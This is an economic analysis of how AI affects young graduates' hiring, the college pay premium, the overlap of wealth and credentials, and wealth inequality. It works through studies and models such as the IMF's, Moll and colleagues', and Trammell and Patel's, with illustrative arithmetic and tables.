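Meng and Chen compare the recent period with earlier recessions. They measure the change in young people's employment in AI-exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtract the same difference for older workers. The result for the recent period is −0.178 in log terms. Using the same list of exposed industries, they get −0.168 and −0.193 for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths, when no employer could have used a language model. Young people in these industries apparently suffer whenever hiring slows, which makes it harder to attribute the recent result to AI.

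But the earlier falls followed recessions, and there has been no recession since 2022. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas their employment now seems to have held steady or grown slightly. So the comparison shows that the pattern is not unique to AI, but it doesn't identify the cause of the latest fall. The result is also less robust in the household survey, where the estimate shrinks from −0.127 to −0.020 when jobs and states are weighted differently.

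A better test would compare employers that adopted AI with employers that did not. Meng and Chen report that such studies conflict. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline in early careers linked to adoption. In the United States, one study found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, while another found that firms that adopted Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. The Danish finding matters because an effect of the technology itself should appear in any country that uses it widely, though differences in employment law and in how firms use AI could hide it.

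AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs, especially those where it can do the work with little help. The 19 per cent shortfall is too high an estimate of AI's effect because it includes other problems affecting educated young people. The Economic Policy Institute found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, which suggests that part of the problem is being young when employers are hiring few people of any kind.

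### Have graduates lost, or have non-graduates gained?

According to The College Investor, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent after inflation between 2022 and 2026, the first such fall in data that go back to 1979, while non-graduates' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent. In log terms (−0.020 and +0.032), non-graduates' gains account for roughly three fifths of the narrowing of the pay gap, and graduates' losses for two fifths.

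If a typical non-graduate earned $25 an hour in 2022, a graduate would have earned $46.75. By 2026 the non-graduate would earn $25.83 and the graduate $45.82, in 2022 prices. That narrows the gap from $21.75 to $19.99, which still leaves the graduate far ahead.

AI is a better explanation for the graduates' loss than for the non-graduates' gain. The estimate of 0.086 implies that AI lowered the average graduate's pay by about 4 per cent and the average non-graduate's by about 2.6 per cent, compared with a job that has no exposure. If this estimate is right, something else raised non-graduates' pay by more than AI lowered it. Employers competing for scarce workers in low-paid jobs may have done so. AI could also have helped non-graduates indirectly, for instance by creating construction work on data centres, but comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations cannot measure that.

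New graduates' troubles explain very little of the change in the premium. Suppose people who graduated in the past four years make up a tenth of all working graduates, and a tenth of these recent graduates studied the subjects most exposed to AI. A 13 per cent fall in that group's earnings would lower graduates' average pay by 0.1 × 0.1 × 13, or 0.13 per cent. For average pay to fall by 2 per cent, many older graduates must be earning less in real terms too. Most of their jobs have survived, but their pay has not kept up with prices.

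Some of the fall in the average may come from more people having degrees. According to McKay, the share of the labour force aged 25 and over with a degree rose from 31 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in January 2025. If someone who would once have been a well-paid non-graduate becomes a below-average graduate, graduates' average pay falls even though nobody earns less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Chandar in which falling average skill among graduates explains a sizeable part of the premium's slower growth in recent decades. Falling average skill probably explains less of the drop since 2022, because the mix of people with degrees cannot change much in four years.

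## Are the rich and the credentialed the same people?

Graduates' pay has lagged since 2022, but many graduates also own shares, which rose over the same years. Whether AI helps or hurts them therefore depends partly on how far the wealthy and the credentialed overlap. Most graduates are not rich. But according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of U.S. Household Wealth*, households headed by graduates made up 41.5 per cent of American households at the end of 2024 and held 74.9 per cent of household wealth.

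### The overlap in each direction

The richest tenth of households held 67.2 per cent of wealth at the end of 2024, and non-graduate households held 25.1 per cent. Even if all non-graduate wealth had been in the richest tenth, graduates would still have owned 63 per cent of that tenth's wealth. The true figure must be higher, since millions of non-graduates outside the richest tenth own a home and some savings.

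Graduate households are 41.5 per cent of all households, so the richest 1 per cent can make up at most 2.4 per cent of them, and the richest tenth at most 24 per cent. Gowder, using the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, puts the median net worth of graduate households at about $464,000, roughly an eighth of the median for the richest tenth of families. The mean for graduate households was $1.92 million, because a few very large fortunes raise the average.

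Averages exaggerate how much wealth a degree brings. Michigan Future's *The huge household net worth BA premium* reports an average of $2.24 million for graduate households at the end of 2025 and $486,000 for households with a high school diploma. It attributes the gap to decades of higher pay, which let graduates invest more. But if everyone in the top 1 per cent had a degree, leaving them out would cut the ratio of average graduate to non-graduate wealth in late 2024 from 4.2 to about 2.5. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from family money, since children of wealthy parents are more likely both to finish college and to inherit.

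Graduates held only 48.6 per cent of wealth in 1989, according to Duren's *As the 1 percent get richer*. Their share has risen since then mostly because there are more graduates. Michigan Future's ratios imply that they headed no more than about a quarter of households in 1989. If their wealth relative to other people's had stayed the same, their growing numbers would have raised their share to at least 67 per cent. The rest of the increase came from a wider wealth gap between households. The average graduate household had 3.3 times as much as the average high school household in 1989 and 4.6 times as much in 2025.

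The AI boom may have further widened the wealth gap between graduates and non-graduates. Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues (2026) find in *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* that graduates' wealth has grown especially fast since 2023, while their pay advantage has shrunk. Since 2019, however, wealth has grown at similar rates across education groups.

### Can shares make up for lost pay?

*The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Morgan Stanley think affluent Americans "may be safer than advertised" from AI because of their investments. By the economists' figures, nearly 70 per cent of workers in highly exposed jobs have a degree, compared with about 10 per cent in jobs with low exposure. But college-educated households own 85 per cent of directly held shares and mutual funds. The top fifth of earners own 87 per cent, and households over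 55 own 79 per cent.

The bank calculates that a top-earning household needs its portfolio to rise by 4 per cent to offset a 1 per cent fall in labour income. Lichtenberg does not explain what "offset" means, and on simple accounting the figure is far too high. The top fifth have $8.3 trillion in labour income and $49.8 trillion in shares. A 1 per cent fall in their labour income is $83 billion, which a 0.17 per cent rise in their shares would cover.

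The claim makes more sense if it concerns spending. When shares rise, their owners spend only a small part of the gain. Economists call this the equity wealth effect, and *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) uses it to project how far a crash would reduce consumption. A 4 per cent gain on $49.8 trillion is about $2 trillion. If households spend 4 cents of each extra dollar, their spending rises by $80 billion, roughly offsetting $83 billion of lost pay they would otherwise have spent. The same arithmetic works for a permanent pay cut if investments return 4 per cent a year, because an extra $2 trillion would then produce about $80 billion every year. Both readings are guesses that fit the numbers.

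| Households by income | Labour income, $ trillion | Shares, $ trillion | Gain equal to 1% of labour income | Gain needed at 4 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 8.3 | 49.8 | 0.17% | 4% |
| Bottom two fifths | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1% | 26% |

The 26 per cent figure is probably too high, because poorer households tend to spend more of each extra dollar. But on either measure, the top fifth need a much smaller rise in share prices.

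These totals are a poor guide to the wealth of a typical household in the top fifth. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own about half of all shares. If they are all among the top fifth of earners, the other 95 per cent of that group own about $21 trillion, or perhaps three times their pay instead of six. A well-paid lawyer of 30 may own almost nothing. Most shareholders are also not among the people AI has hurt so far. Employers have cut back on hiring 22-year-olds, and a rise in a 60-year-old partner's portfolio does not help a graduate whom the firm no longer recruits, though it may help the partner's own children.

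Shares also offset pay lost to AI only if the companies in the portfolio keep the profits. If competition makes AI very cheap, graduates could lose pay while AI shares fall.

### Rich in pay and in capital

The economist Branko Milanovic coined the word "homoploutia", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", for a society in which the same people are rich in both labour income and capital income. *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic, 2021) measures this as the share of Americans in the top tenth by capital income who are also in the top tenth by labour income. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, that share would be 10 per cent. It was about 17 per cent in 1985 and about 30 per cent in 2018. Over roughly the same period, the share of top capital earners who did little or no paid work, putting them in the bottom tenth by labour income, fell from 19 per cent to less than 10.

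The top tenth's share of income rose from 37 to 47 per cent between 1986 and 2020. Berman and Milanovic estimate that homoploutia, the overlap between people with high pay and people with high capital income, accounts for two of those ten points, and the rise in capital's share of income for less than half a point. Most of the rest came from pay and capital income each becoming more unequal. These estimates count against any version of the ownership account that relies only on money moving from workers to owners.

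Milanovic (2025) thinks such an elite can withstand shocks, because its members have capital to fall back on if their skills lose value, and salaries if their investments do. He reports that homoploutia is almost as high in Italy as in the United States, but only 16 per cent in Japan and South Korea and 8 per cent in Brazil and Mexico. In China it was 32 per cent in 2013.

Still, about 70 per cent of the top capital-income group are not in the top tenth by pay. The figures also measure pay rather than degrees, so they do not test Milanovic's plausible description of the new elite as people who attended the best schools.

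It is also unclear how people become rich in both ways. Homoploutia has risen almost exactly in step with pay inequality, which would make sense if high earners save and invest much of what they earn. But two series that both rise for 35 years will correlate closely even if neither causes the other. Heirs to large fortunes may instead have taken highly paid jobs. Milanovic acknowledges that nobody has yet used data that follow the same people over time to find out.

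### When profit is really pay

The line between owners and workers is hardest to draw for people who run their own companies. Smith, Yagan and colleagues linked 11 million American firms to their owners' tax records in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019). The firms were "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax because their profits count as the owners' personal income. A typical firm owned by someone in the top 0.1 per cent of earners is a car dealership, drinks distributor or large law firm with about 100 employees and $20 million in sales.

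Smith and colleagues estimated how much of the profit depended on the owner by studying firms whose owners died before old age. They compared firms whose owners had earned more than $1 million in the year before their death with similar firms whose owners lived. Profits fell by 82 per cent after an owner's death and did not recover. They fell by 83 per cent when owners retired. Averaging across several groups of top earners, Smith and colleagues conclude that about three quarters of these profits are a return to the owner's "human capital". If a dealership makes $1 million a year, about $750,000 depends on the dealer being there, and a passive investor could expect the remaining $250,000.

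When that part is counted as labour income, 67 per cent of people who make over $1 million a year get most of their income from their own work, compared with 35 per cent when only wages are counted. Tax rules help to obscure this by giving some owners a reason to take their pay as profit. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, the researchers' own summary, owners of one common type of company typically save 3.8 percentage points in tax by doing so.

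Piketty, Saez and Zucman treat all the profit of that type of company as capital income. They estimate that labour income makes up 45.4 per cent of the top 1 per cent's income, while Smith and colleagues estimate 52.1 per cent. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both sides attribute roughly half of top incomes to work.

The finding weakens the ownership account more than it supports the education account. Human capital in this study includes an owner's reputation, contacts and ability to extract favourable deals, none of which requires a degree. A drinks distributor can earn these profits without the kind of credential a lawyer needs. The finding also implies that the car dealer is less secure than his assets suggest. If rivals can use AI to do what he does, his profits may fall just as a graduate's wages would. The data end in 2014 and mostly describe mid-sized firms, so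 they offer little evidence about the largest technology fortunes.

### Staff with shares in AI companies

Employees of AI companies fit both the wealth and the credentials accounts of who gains from AI, and official statistics do not capture their gains well. Suppose an Anthropic engineer has 10,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.91 and exercises them when the shares trade at $97.17. She makes $942,600, which counts as labour income in the data that Berman and Milanovic use. If she keeps the shares and they double, she makes another $971,700 in capital gains, which their main figures exclude.

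In the income data, her first million therefore looks like a very high reward for skill, and her second does not appear at all. In the Federal Reserve's wealth data, she counts as a rich graduate. Economists who study equity pay call people like her "human capitalists". She needed her skills to get the job, but if she leaves at 35 to live on her investments, a fall in the value of those skills will not affect her. There are too few people like her to change the overlap nationally.

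### Is ownership replacing qualifications?

In *From human capital to asset ownership*, Tholen (2026), a sociologist at City St George's, University of London, argues that rewards increasingly depend on what people own instead of what they have studied. In Tholen's account, graduates could bargain for good pay because few people had their knowledge. If employers can buy much the same ability cheaply from several AI companies, graduates lose that bargaining power, especially as competition between the companies lowers the price.

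In a fully competitive industry, the savings might then spread to customers and other workers. But Tholen points out that a few firms control the chips and cloud services that all AI depends on, and that customers find it costly to switch. He therefore calls AI a "rentier asset", one whose owners make money by controlling access to something scarce.

He predicts from this that income will go to whoever controls access to AI, degrees will stop protecting workers, and productivity gains will go to the owners of infrastructure. Some of his evidence about degrees is too old to involve generative AI, such as a finding that the lower-paid 60 per cent of American graduates earned less in 2019 than in 2000. He also reports that the proportion of American job advertisements requiring a degree fell from 20.4 to 17.8 per cent between January 2019 and January 2024, which is a small change. He concedes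 that graduates still earn more on average, that elite degrees still create opportunities, and that senior AI engineers will do very well.

His figures on productivity do not clearly support him either. American productivity rose by 86 per cent between 1979 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by only 32 per cent. But Tholen attributes much of this gap to rapid wage growth among top earners. Executives' salaries may be undeserved, but they are payment for a job, so this evidence fits Krugman's 2006 argument better than it fits a shift from qualifications to ownership.

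The link between degrees and wealth has also grown stronger since 1989, although his argument would lead us to expect it to weaken. This does not refute him, because today's older graduates bought their assets with wages from before AI. But work still seems to be the usual way to move up. According to a study published in October 2025 on WID.world, the World Inequality Database's site, labour income drives most upward mobility and capital alone almost never drives it.

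Tholen is more convincing about graduates losing bargaining power than about who gains from it. He says his argument does not require AI companies to make unusually high profits, and notes that many are losing money. That makes the argument hard to test. If competition eventually removes the profits, customers will gain at graduates' expense, and ownership will not replace qualifications as the source of reward.

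### Young graduates and older owners

Treating the rich and the credentialed as one group is most misleading about young graduates. At the end of 2024, people born since 1981 headed 35.1 per cent of households but held 10.1 per cent of wealth.

After inflation, young people's households had 35 per cent more wealth on average than baby boomers' households had at a similar age. But they have fallen further behind the national average, with about 29 per cent of it in 2024, compared with about 46 per cent for baby boomer households in 1989. This may be why Wolfe (2026), in *Morgan Stanley senior economist*, describes millennials as both richer and poorer than people think. The comparison is rough because, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Average Wealth for Younger Generations Continues To Exceed Past Generations* (2026) points out, the youngest group now covers everyone from 18 to 43.

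Some older people own assets but have no degree. If college-educated households hold 85 per cent of directly held shares, other households hold the remaining 15 per cent, worth about $8.6 trillion on Morgan Stanley's totals. Some of these owners look poor in income statistics. The lowest-income fifth of households has an average wealth of $180,000, three times the average for the less wealthy half of the country, probably because it includes many retired people.

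A retired electrician with a paid-off house and an index fund has gained from the AI boom. If AI makes lawyers and accountants cheaper, he gains again as their customer.

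## Can AI narrow pay gaps and still widen wealth gaps?

AI can narrow pay gaps and widen wealth gaps if it takes over the work of the people who own the most. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) model this case for the United Kingdom in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. In their main scenario, AI makes pay more equal by lowering the wages of well-paid workers and raising those of low-paid workers. It also raises the return on capital, which makes wealth less equal. The wage result nearly disappears when they change one assumption, while the wealth result hardly changes, mainly because a different assumption produces it.

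### Exposure and assets in Britain

The data come from a survey of 28,588 British employees between 2016 and early 2020. Rockall and colleagues ranked occupations by how much AI's abilities overlap with those the job needs. They classed the highest-ranked occupations as exposed, up to 30 per cent of all hours worked. Over 60 per cent of workers in the top tenth by income are in exposed jobs, compared with under 20 per cent in the bottom tenth. By contrast, earlier automation, which replaced routine tasks, exposed nearly half of the workers on the lowest incomes but fewer than a fifth of those on high incomes.

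High earners also have the most wealth, keep more of it in shares and other risky assets, and get the smallest part of their income from wages. The survey results are sorted by income rather than education, so they describe graduates only roughly. The results also leave out the self-employed, including many business owners whose profits are partly pay for their own work.

The exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, matched millions of conversations with Claude to occupations to see where people actually use AI. In nearly every country, use was tilted towards better-paid jobs, which supports the British ranking. But the average wage of the occupations involved fell by 5.5 per cent in 13 months, as use spread from software into teaching, sales and office work. Some of this may reflect a change in who uses Claude.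 If the spread is real, AI's effects will be less concentrated in better-paid jobs than the index implies.

### From tasks to wages

The model divides workers into groups by income. Each group has its own tasks, and firms use capital (machines and software) for every task that capital can do, because the model assumes it is cheaper. AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do. A group's wage is then:

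wage = share of tasks left to labour × (group's weight in output ÷ number of workers in the group) × total output

The weight is the share of the economy's output that comes from the group's tasks. AI lowers the first term for exposed workers and raises total output for everyone.

Suppose labour's share of the tasks in graduate jobs falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and total output rises by 10 per cent. Graduate wages fall by about 8 per cent, because (0.5 ÷ 0.6) × 1.10 is about 0.917. Workers in unexposed jobs keep all their tasks, so their wages rise by 10 per cent. If graduates used to earn twice as much as these workers, they now earn 1.67 times as much.

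Whether a graduate ends up poorer depends on what she owns. With wages of 100, she loses 8.3. To make up for it, her capital income must rise by about 42 per cent if it starts at 20, but only about 8 per cent if it starts at 100.

Most well-paid households are closer to the lower figure for capital income. Based on Morgan Stanley totals reported by Fortune (2026), the top fifth of American earners own shares worth six times their annual pay. At a 4 per cent return, those shares yield 24 of capital income for every 100 of wages, and that income would need to rise by about 35 per cent. A typical household in the group owns fewer shares and would need a larger rise.

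### Why the return on capital rises

The IMF model adapts one from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022). Firms need more capital when they automate, and that capital has to come from savings. Many textbook models assume that savers will eventually supply any amount at the old return. In those models, the return rises only temporarily, and workers receive all the lasting gains from automation.

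Moll and colleagues assume instead that fortunes do not last. Every household has a 4.5 per cent chance each year of losing everything it owns, which represents failed businesses, heirs who spend the money and similar events. Households therefore have to keep rebuilding wealth from their wages, and they hold more capital only if it earns a higher return. When Moll and colleagues put American automation from 1980 to 2014 into a simple version of the model, the return rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent. With all returns reinvested, $100,000 grows in 30 years to about $661,000 at the lower rate and $805,000 at the higher one.

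A higher return also leaves less for wages. In a competitive economy, the gain in productivity is divided like this:

productivity growth = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

Moll and colleagues estimate that automation raised productivity by about 2.5 per cent, with capital initially receiving 34.5 per cent of income. If the cost of capital had stayed the same, average wages would have risen by 3.8 per cent (2.5 ÷ 0.655). If it had risen by 10 per cent, wages would have fallen by about 1.5 per cent. That cost includes depreciation, so a 10 per cent rise adds only about one percentage point to the return on capital.

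This mechanism also bears on Berman and Milanovic's finding that capital's rising share of income explains very little of the growth in top incomes. Moll and colleagues agree that the direct effect is small. With ownership unchanged, an extra percentage point of capital share would have added only about 0.07 points to the income share of the top 1 per cent in 1980. In their model, most of the effect comes from more concentrated ownership, because a higher return lets households that avoid losses pull further ahead each year.

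The return in the simple version rises by about 11 per cent (from 6.5 to 7.2). If AI had the same effect, both graduates would lose 8 in wages, while the one with capital income of 20 would gain about 2 and the one with capital income of 100 would gain about 11. To break even, a graduate would need capital income of about 77 for every 100 of wages, which few people who work for a living have. On these numbers AI would make most graduates poorer, even though graduates as a group own most of the wealth.

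### The IMF results

Rockall and colleagues compare the economy before and after each technology has had its full effect. Changes in the Gini coefficients and the capital share are in percentage points.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
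| AI also complements workers | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In the main AI scenario, the wage Gini would fall from 0.400 to about 0.383, while the wealth Gini would rise from 0.600 to about 0.672. Wage inequality falls because low earners gain from higher output while high earners lose tasks. People with the very highest incomes still end up much better off, because their extra capital income exceeds their lost wages. Earlier automation raised both Ginis because the workers it displaced were poorly paid and owned little.

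Output rises by more than a tenth, but the average wage hardly rises, and nearly all of the growth goes to owners of capital. Wage inequality falls even though workers as a group gain little, because low earners gain roughly what high earners lose.

The wealth Gini rises by about seven points in each of the three scenarios where the capital share rises by 5.5 points, whichever workers lose tasks. When the capital share rises by nearly twice as much, so does the wealth Gini, which means that in both cases it grows by about 1.3 points for each point of capital share. The finding that AI widens wealth gaps therefore depends on whether AI raises the capital share, and very little on anything else about AI. Moll and colleagues note that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on the top of the wealth distribution. Krugman left open in 2012 whether technology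 or monopoly power was behind the fall in labour's share, but the effect on top wealth is the same either way.

It is also doubtful that the displaced high earners are the ones who collect the higher return. In the model by Moll and colleagues, only some households can invest in businesses, and these investors come equally from every skill group. As returns rise, people with modest wages and very large capital incomes fill the top of the income distribution. The IMF version lets 10 per cent of households invest in this way and otherwise appears to keep the same arrangement. If so, the link between high pay and share ownership, which the British survey shows clearly, is weaker in the model than in reality.

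### How much depends on complementarity

The wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points if AI makes some workers' remaining tasks more valuable. Rockall and colleagues model this by giving those workers more weight in output. They base the increase on an index of job conditions that make it harder for AI to replace a person, and well-paid jobs score higher on it.

In the earlier example, suppose graduate jobs and unexposed jobs each provide half of output, and complementarity raises the graduates' weight from 0.50 to 0.55. Graduate wages are then multiplied by 0.917 × 1.10, or 1.008, a rise of nearly 1 per cent. Because the weights must add up to one, the weight of unexposed jobs falls to 0.45, and wages in those jobs are multiplied by 1.10 × 0.90, or 0.99. This modest amount of complementarity is enough to cancel the narrowing and widen the pay gap slightly.

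Rockall and colleagues also model a case in which complementarity raises productivity across the whole economy. Average wages then grow by 1.6 per cent and all workers are better off, but each Gini coefficient changes by as much as before.

Some evidence suggests that AI complements skilled workers. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Cleveland Fed paper, estimates how easily AI hardware can replace the combination of skilled labour and ordinary equipment in the American economy. It finds an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89, where any value below 1 means the two are complements. But 0.89 is close to 1, and the paper puts AI's weight in production at only about 2.4 per cent. The estimate describes an economy that was barely using AI, and the relationship could change as AI learns to do more. This evidence makes the small fall in wage inequality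 somewhat more believable than the larger one, at least for the next few years.

### If the shock is a different size

Nobody knows how much AI will raise the capital share. Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise it by as much between 2014 and 2048 as it rose between 1980 and 2014. This assumption makes AI easy to compare with earlier automation, but it is not a forecast, and about eight years of the later period had passed before ChatGPT appeared.

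If the true rise in the capital share is smaller, both effects shrink. If competition makes AI companies pass the savings on to customers and the capital share does not rise, the model does not imply a wider wealth gap.

It could also be larger. In the last row of the table, firms adopt AI only where it saves them money. Replacing an hour of a lawyer's work saves more than replacing an hour of a cleaner's, so firms adopt more AI than they did earlier machines, and both the narrowing of pay and the widening of wealth roughly double. This version, which Rockall and colleagues use to simulate a tax on capital, assumes that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 per cent over 34 years, as the price of industrial robots did. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that the price of AI chips, adjusted for quality, fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. Chips are only part of the cost of adoption, since firms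 also have to reorganise their work, but 80 per cent still looks low.

### If workers can change occupation

Workers in the IMF model stay in their occupation for life, even if its pay collapses. This matters because the wage equation divides each group's weight by the number of people in it. If 100 graduates earned 100 each before AI and 100 other workers earned 50 each, they earn about 92 and 55 after AI, without complementarity. The table shows what happens if ten people then switch groups and total output stays the same.

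| | Graduate jobs | Unexposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 92 | 55 |
| Ten graduates move down | 102 | 50 |
| Ten others move up | 83 | 61 |

If displaced graduates crowd into other work, the pay gap between graduate jobs and other jobs returns to about where it started, although the ten graduates who moved have lost half their pay. If AI lets other workers do graduate jobs, the gap narrows much further than Rockall and colleagues predict.

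Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, expect workers to move upwards. Their model follows American workers who choose occupations, learn on the job and can switch at a cost. They estimated it from a survey that has tracked the same people since 1979, and used language models to rate how AI would change each task. AI can do a task by itself, make people faster at it, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. In their middle scenario, the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 per cent, which would turn a ratio of 5 into 3.8. Simplification accounts for most of this fall, because it opens jobs to people who could not do them before.

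Althoff and Reichardt therefore reach the same conclusion about pay as Rockall and colleagues, but through a different mechanism. In the IMF model, well-paid workers lose tasks to machines, while in Althoff and Reichardt's model they also lose their protection from competition. If less skilled people are slower to take up AI, the wage ratio in this second model still falls by 15 per cent, but the average wage gain drops from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

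Their model also partly supports Karp's forecast. Skills taught in engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value, while those taught in law, political science and philosophy lose it. But people in the model spend everything they earn each year, so it can't be used to test whether wealth gaps widen. It also leaves out licences, which could keep many workers out of jobs that AI makes them capable of doing.

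AI could also widen pay gaps. Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation displaces less skilled workers and makes it harder for them to move up. Reversing only the assumption about moving up substantially raises output, consumption and the amount of capital in the model. The pessimistic version is a stress test rather than a prediction, but Edlich and Slok did find the largest wage losses among the lowest-paid workers exposed to AI. If that pattern spreads, AI will resemble earlier automation, and both pay and wealth gaps will grow.

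### If people lose their jobs

In the IMF model, a worker who loses tasks earns less but always stays employed. This assumption is a big reason AI looks equalising in the model. In the same example as before, 100 graduates earn 100 each and 100 other workers earn 50 each. Suppose AI cuts the graduates' total pay by a tenth.

| How graduates lose the money | Gini of pay |
|---|---|
| Before the loss | 0.167 |
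| Every graduate's pay falls to 90 | 0.143 |
| Ten graduates lose their jobs and earn nothing | 0.211 |
| Ten graduates lose their jobs and receive benefits of 40 | 0.178 |

The graduates lose the same total pay in each case, but inequality falls if they share the loss and rises if a few of them bear all of it, even with fairly generous benefits.

Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, find this pattern in a more realistic setting. In their central scenario, 7 per cent of jobs disappear, mostly in better-off households, while the remaining workers get a raise and returns on capital rise slightly. They then apply Ireland's taxes and benefits, which offset about half of the loss at the top and most of it at the bottom. Middle- and higher-income households lose the most on average, yet the Gini coefficient for household income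 rises in every scenario. They assume the job losses based on an American forecast. Their survey data also miss much of the capital income of the richest 1 per cent, so the true increase in inequality could be larger.

The payroll data on young workers strengthen this objection, because employers cut hiring for jobs exposed to AI but left base pay almost unchanged. Graduates who don't get those jobs therefore bear the whole loss.

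### If British owners do not get the return

The wealth result requires a lasting rise in the return on capital, and there is some evidence of one in the past. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on American business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, while interest rates on safe assets fell. Their model can explain both trends, but rising monopoly profits can too.

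If savers supplied unlimited capital at the old rate of return, the outcome would be much more equal. Moll and colleagues modelled this case for American automation and found that incomes rose by 10 to 18 per cent at every income level. If savers are less willing to supply capital than in the IMF model, wages are lower and the highest incomes rise further.

The model also sets the price of capital equal to the cost of producing it, so it has no stock market boom. Instead, the wealth gap widens slowly as owners reinvest a higher return over decades. The recent gains in the Federal Reserve's data came mostly from share prices, so they don't test the model.

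For Britain, the return may also go to people abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the ordinary return on machines from the fees that AI companies charge for using their models. If those companies are American, the fees British firms pay leave the country. In the simulation, the fees amount to about an eighth of output, and foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the capital stock. These figures depend on assumed values rather than British data, but the direction is plausible, and it would change the IMF result. Pay gaps in Britain could narrow while much of the extra wealth went to shareholders in the United States. British households would share in that wealth only through American shares held by them or their pension funds, and the best-paid households own the most of these shares.

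## Which division survives if AI can do almost all work?

The IMF model leaves most tasks to people. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers inequality under "full automation", in which capital is plentiful and machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages. But Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a steep global tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever is richest when the change comes, or to their heirs. They do not predict when any of this will happen.

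The argument rests on four premises. The first is that capital becomes able to replace labour completely. The second is that capital's share of national income therefore approaches 100 per cent as machines multiply. The third is that ownership of capital is already very unequal. The fourth is that rich people save a larger share of their income than others do and earn higher returns on their savings, so the gap keeps growing.

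### Piketty's theory of accumulation

The premise about saving comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty, author of *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In Trammell and Patel's restatement, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Their returns are higher because they can afford better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

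Faster saving by the rich does not have to make incomes more unequal, though. A worker can use only so many hammers, so if owners keep buying them, they have to compete for the same workers, which lowers the return on each hammer and raises wages. If the return falls fast enough, the owners' share of national income shrinks. Piketty thought the return had not fallen that fast. Trammell and Patel think it had, but that it probably will not in the future.

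### Ten times as much capital

What happens to owners' share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In a constant-elasticity production function, the elasticity σ stays the same however much capital there is. The formulas that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give for such a function imply that, with unchanged technology:

capital share ÷ labour share = a constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

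Suppose capital receives 35 per cent of income and labour 65, a ratio of 0.54, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth, or 0.054, and capital's share drops to about 5 per cent. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.70, and capital's share rises to about 63 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Wages, compared with before | Owners' total income, compared with before |
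|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.1 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 63% | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Infinite | 84% | Unchanged | 10 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, owners who accumulate ten times as many machines end up with a fifth of their original income. If the elasticity is 2, the same accumulation cuts labour's share of income from 65 to 37 per cent. Wages still rise by about three quarters, but workers fall further behind owners.

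Workers can fare worse in a more detailed model. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI separately from ordinary equipment. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about 3.

Trammell and Patel have good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1 so far. Capital's share in rich countries has moved between 20 and 40 per cent for centuries without a lasting rise, although workers now have vastly more equipment. The most advanced economies tend to have smaller capital shares where there is more capital per worker. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies finds that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors mostly try to save labour, as we would expect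 if labour is the scarce input. And if machines could already replace workers easily, growth should have accelerated as machines accumulated, but it has been fairly steady in the leading economies.

Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had unusually little capital relative to output. If the elasticity were below 1, capital's share should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital heavily at the time, and that Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern after removing housing and adjusting for depreciation and prices.

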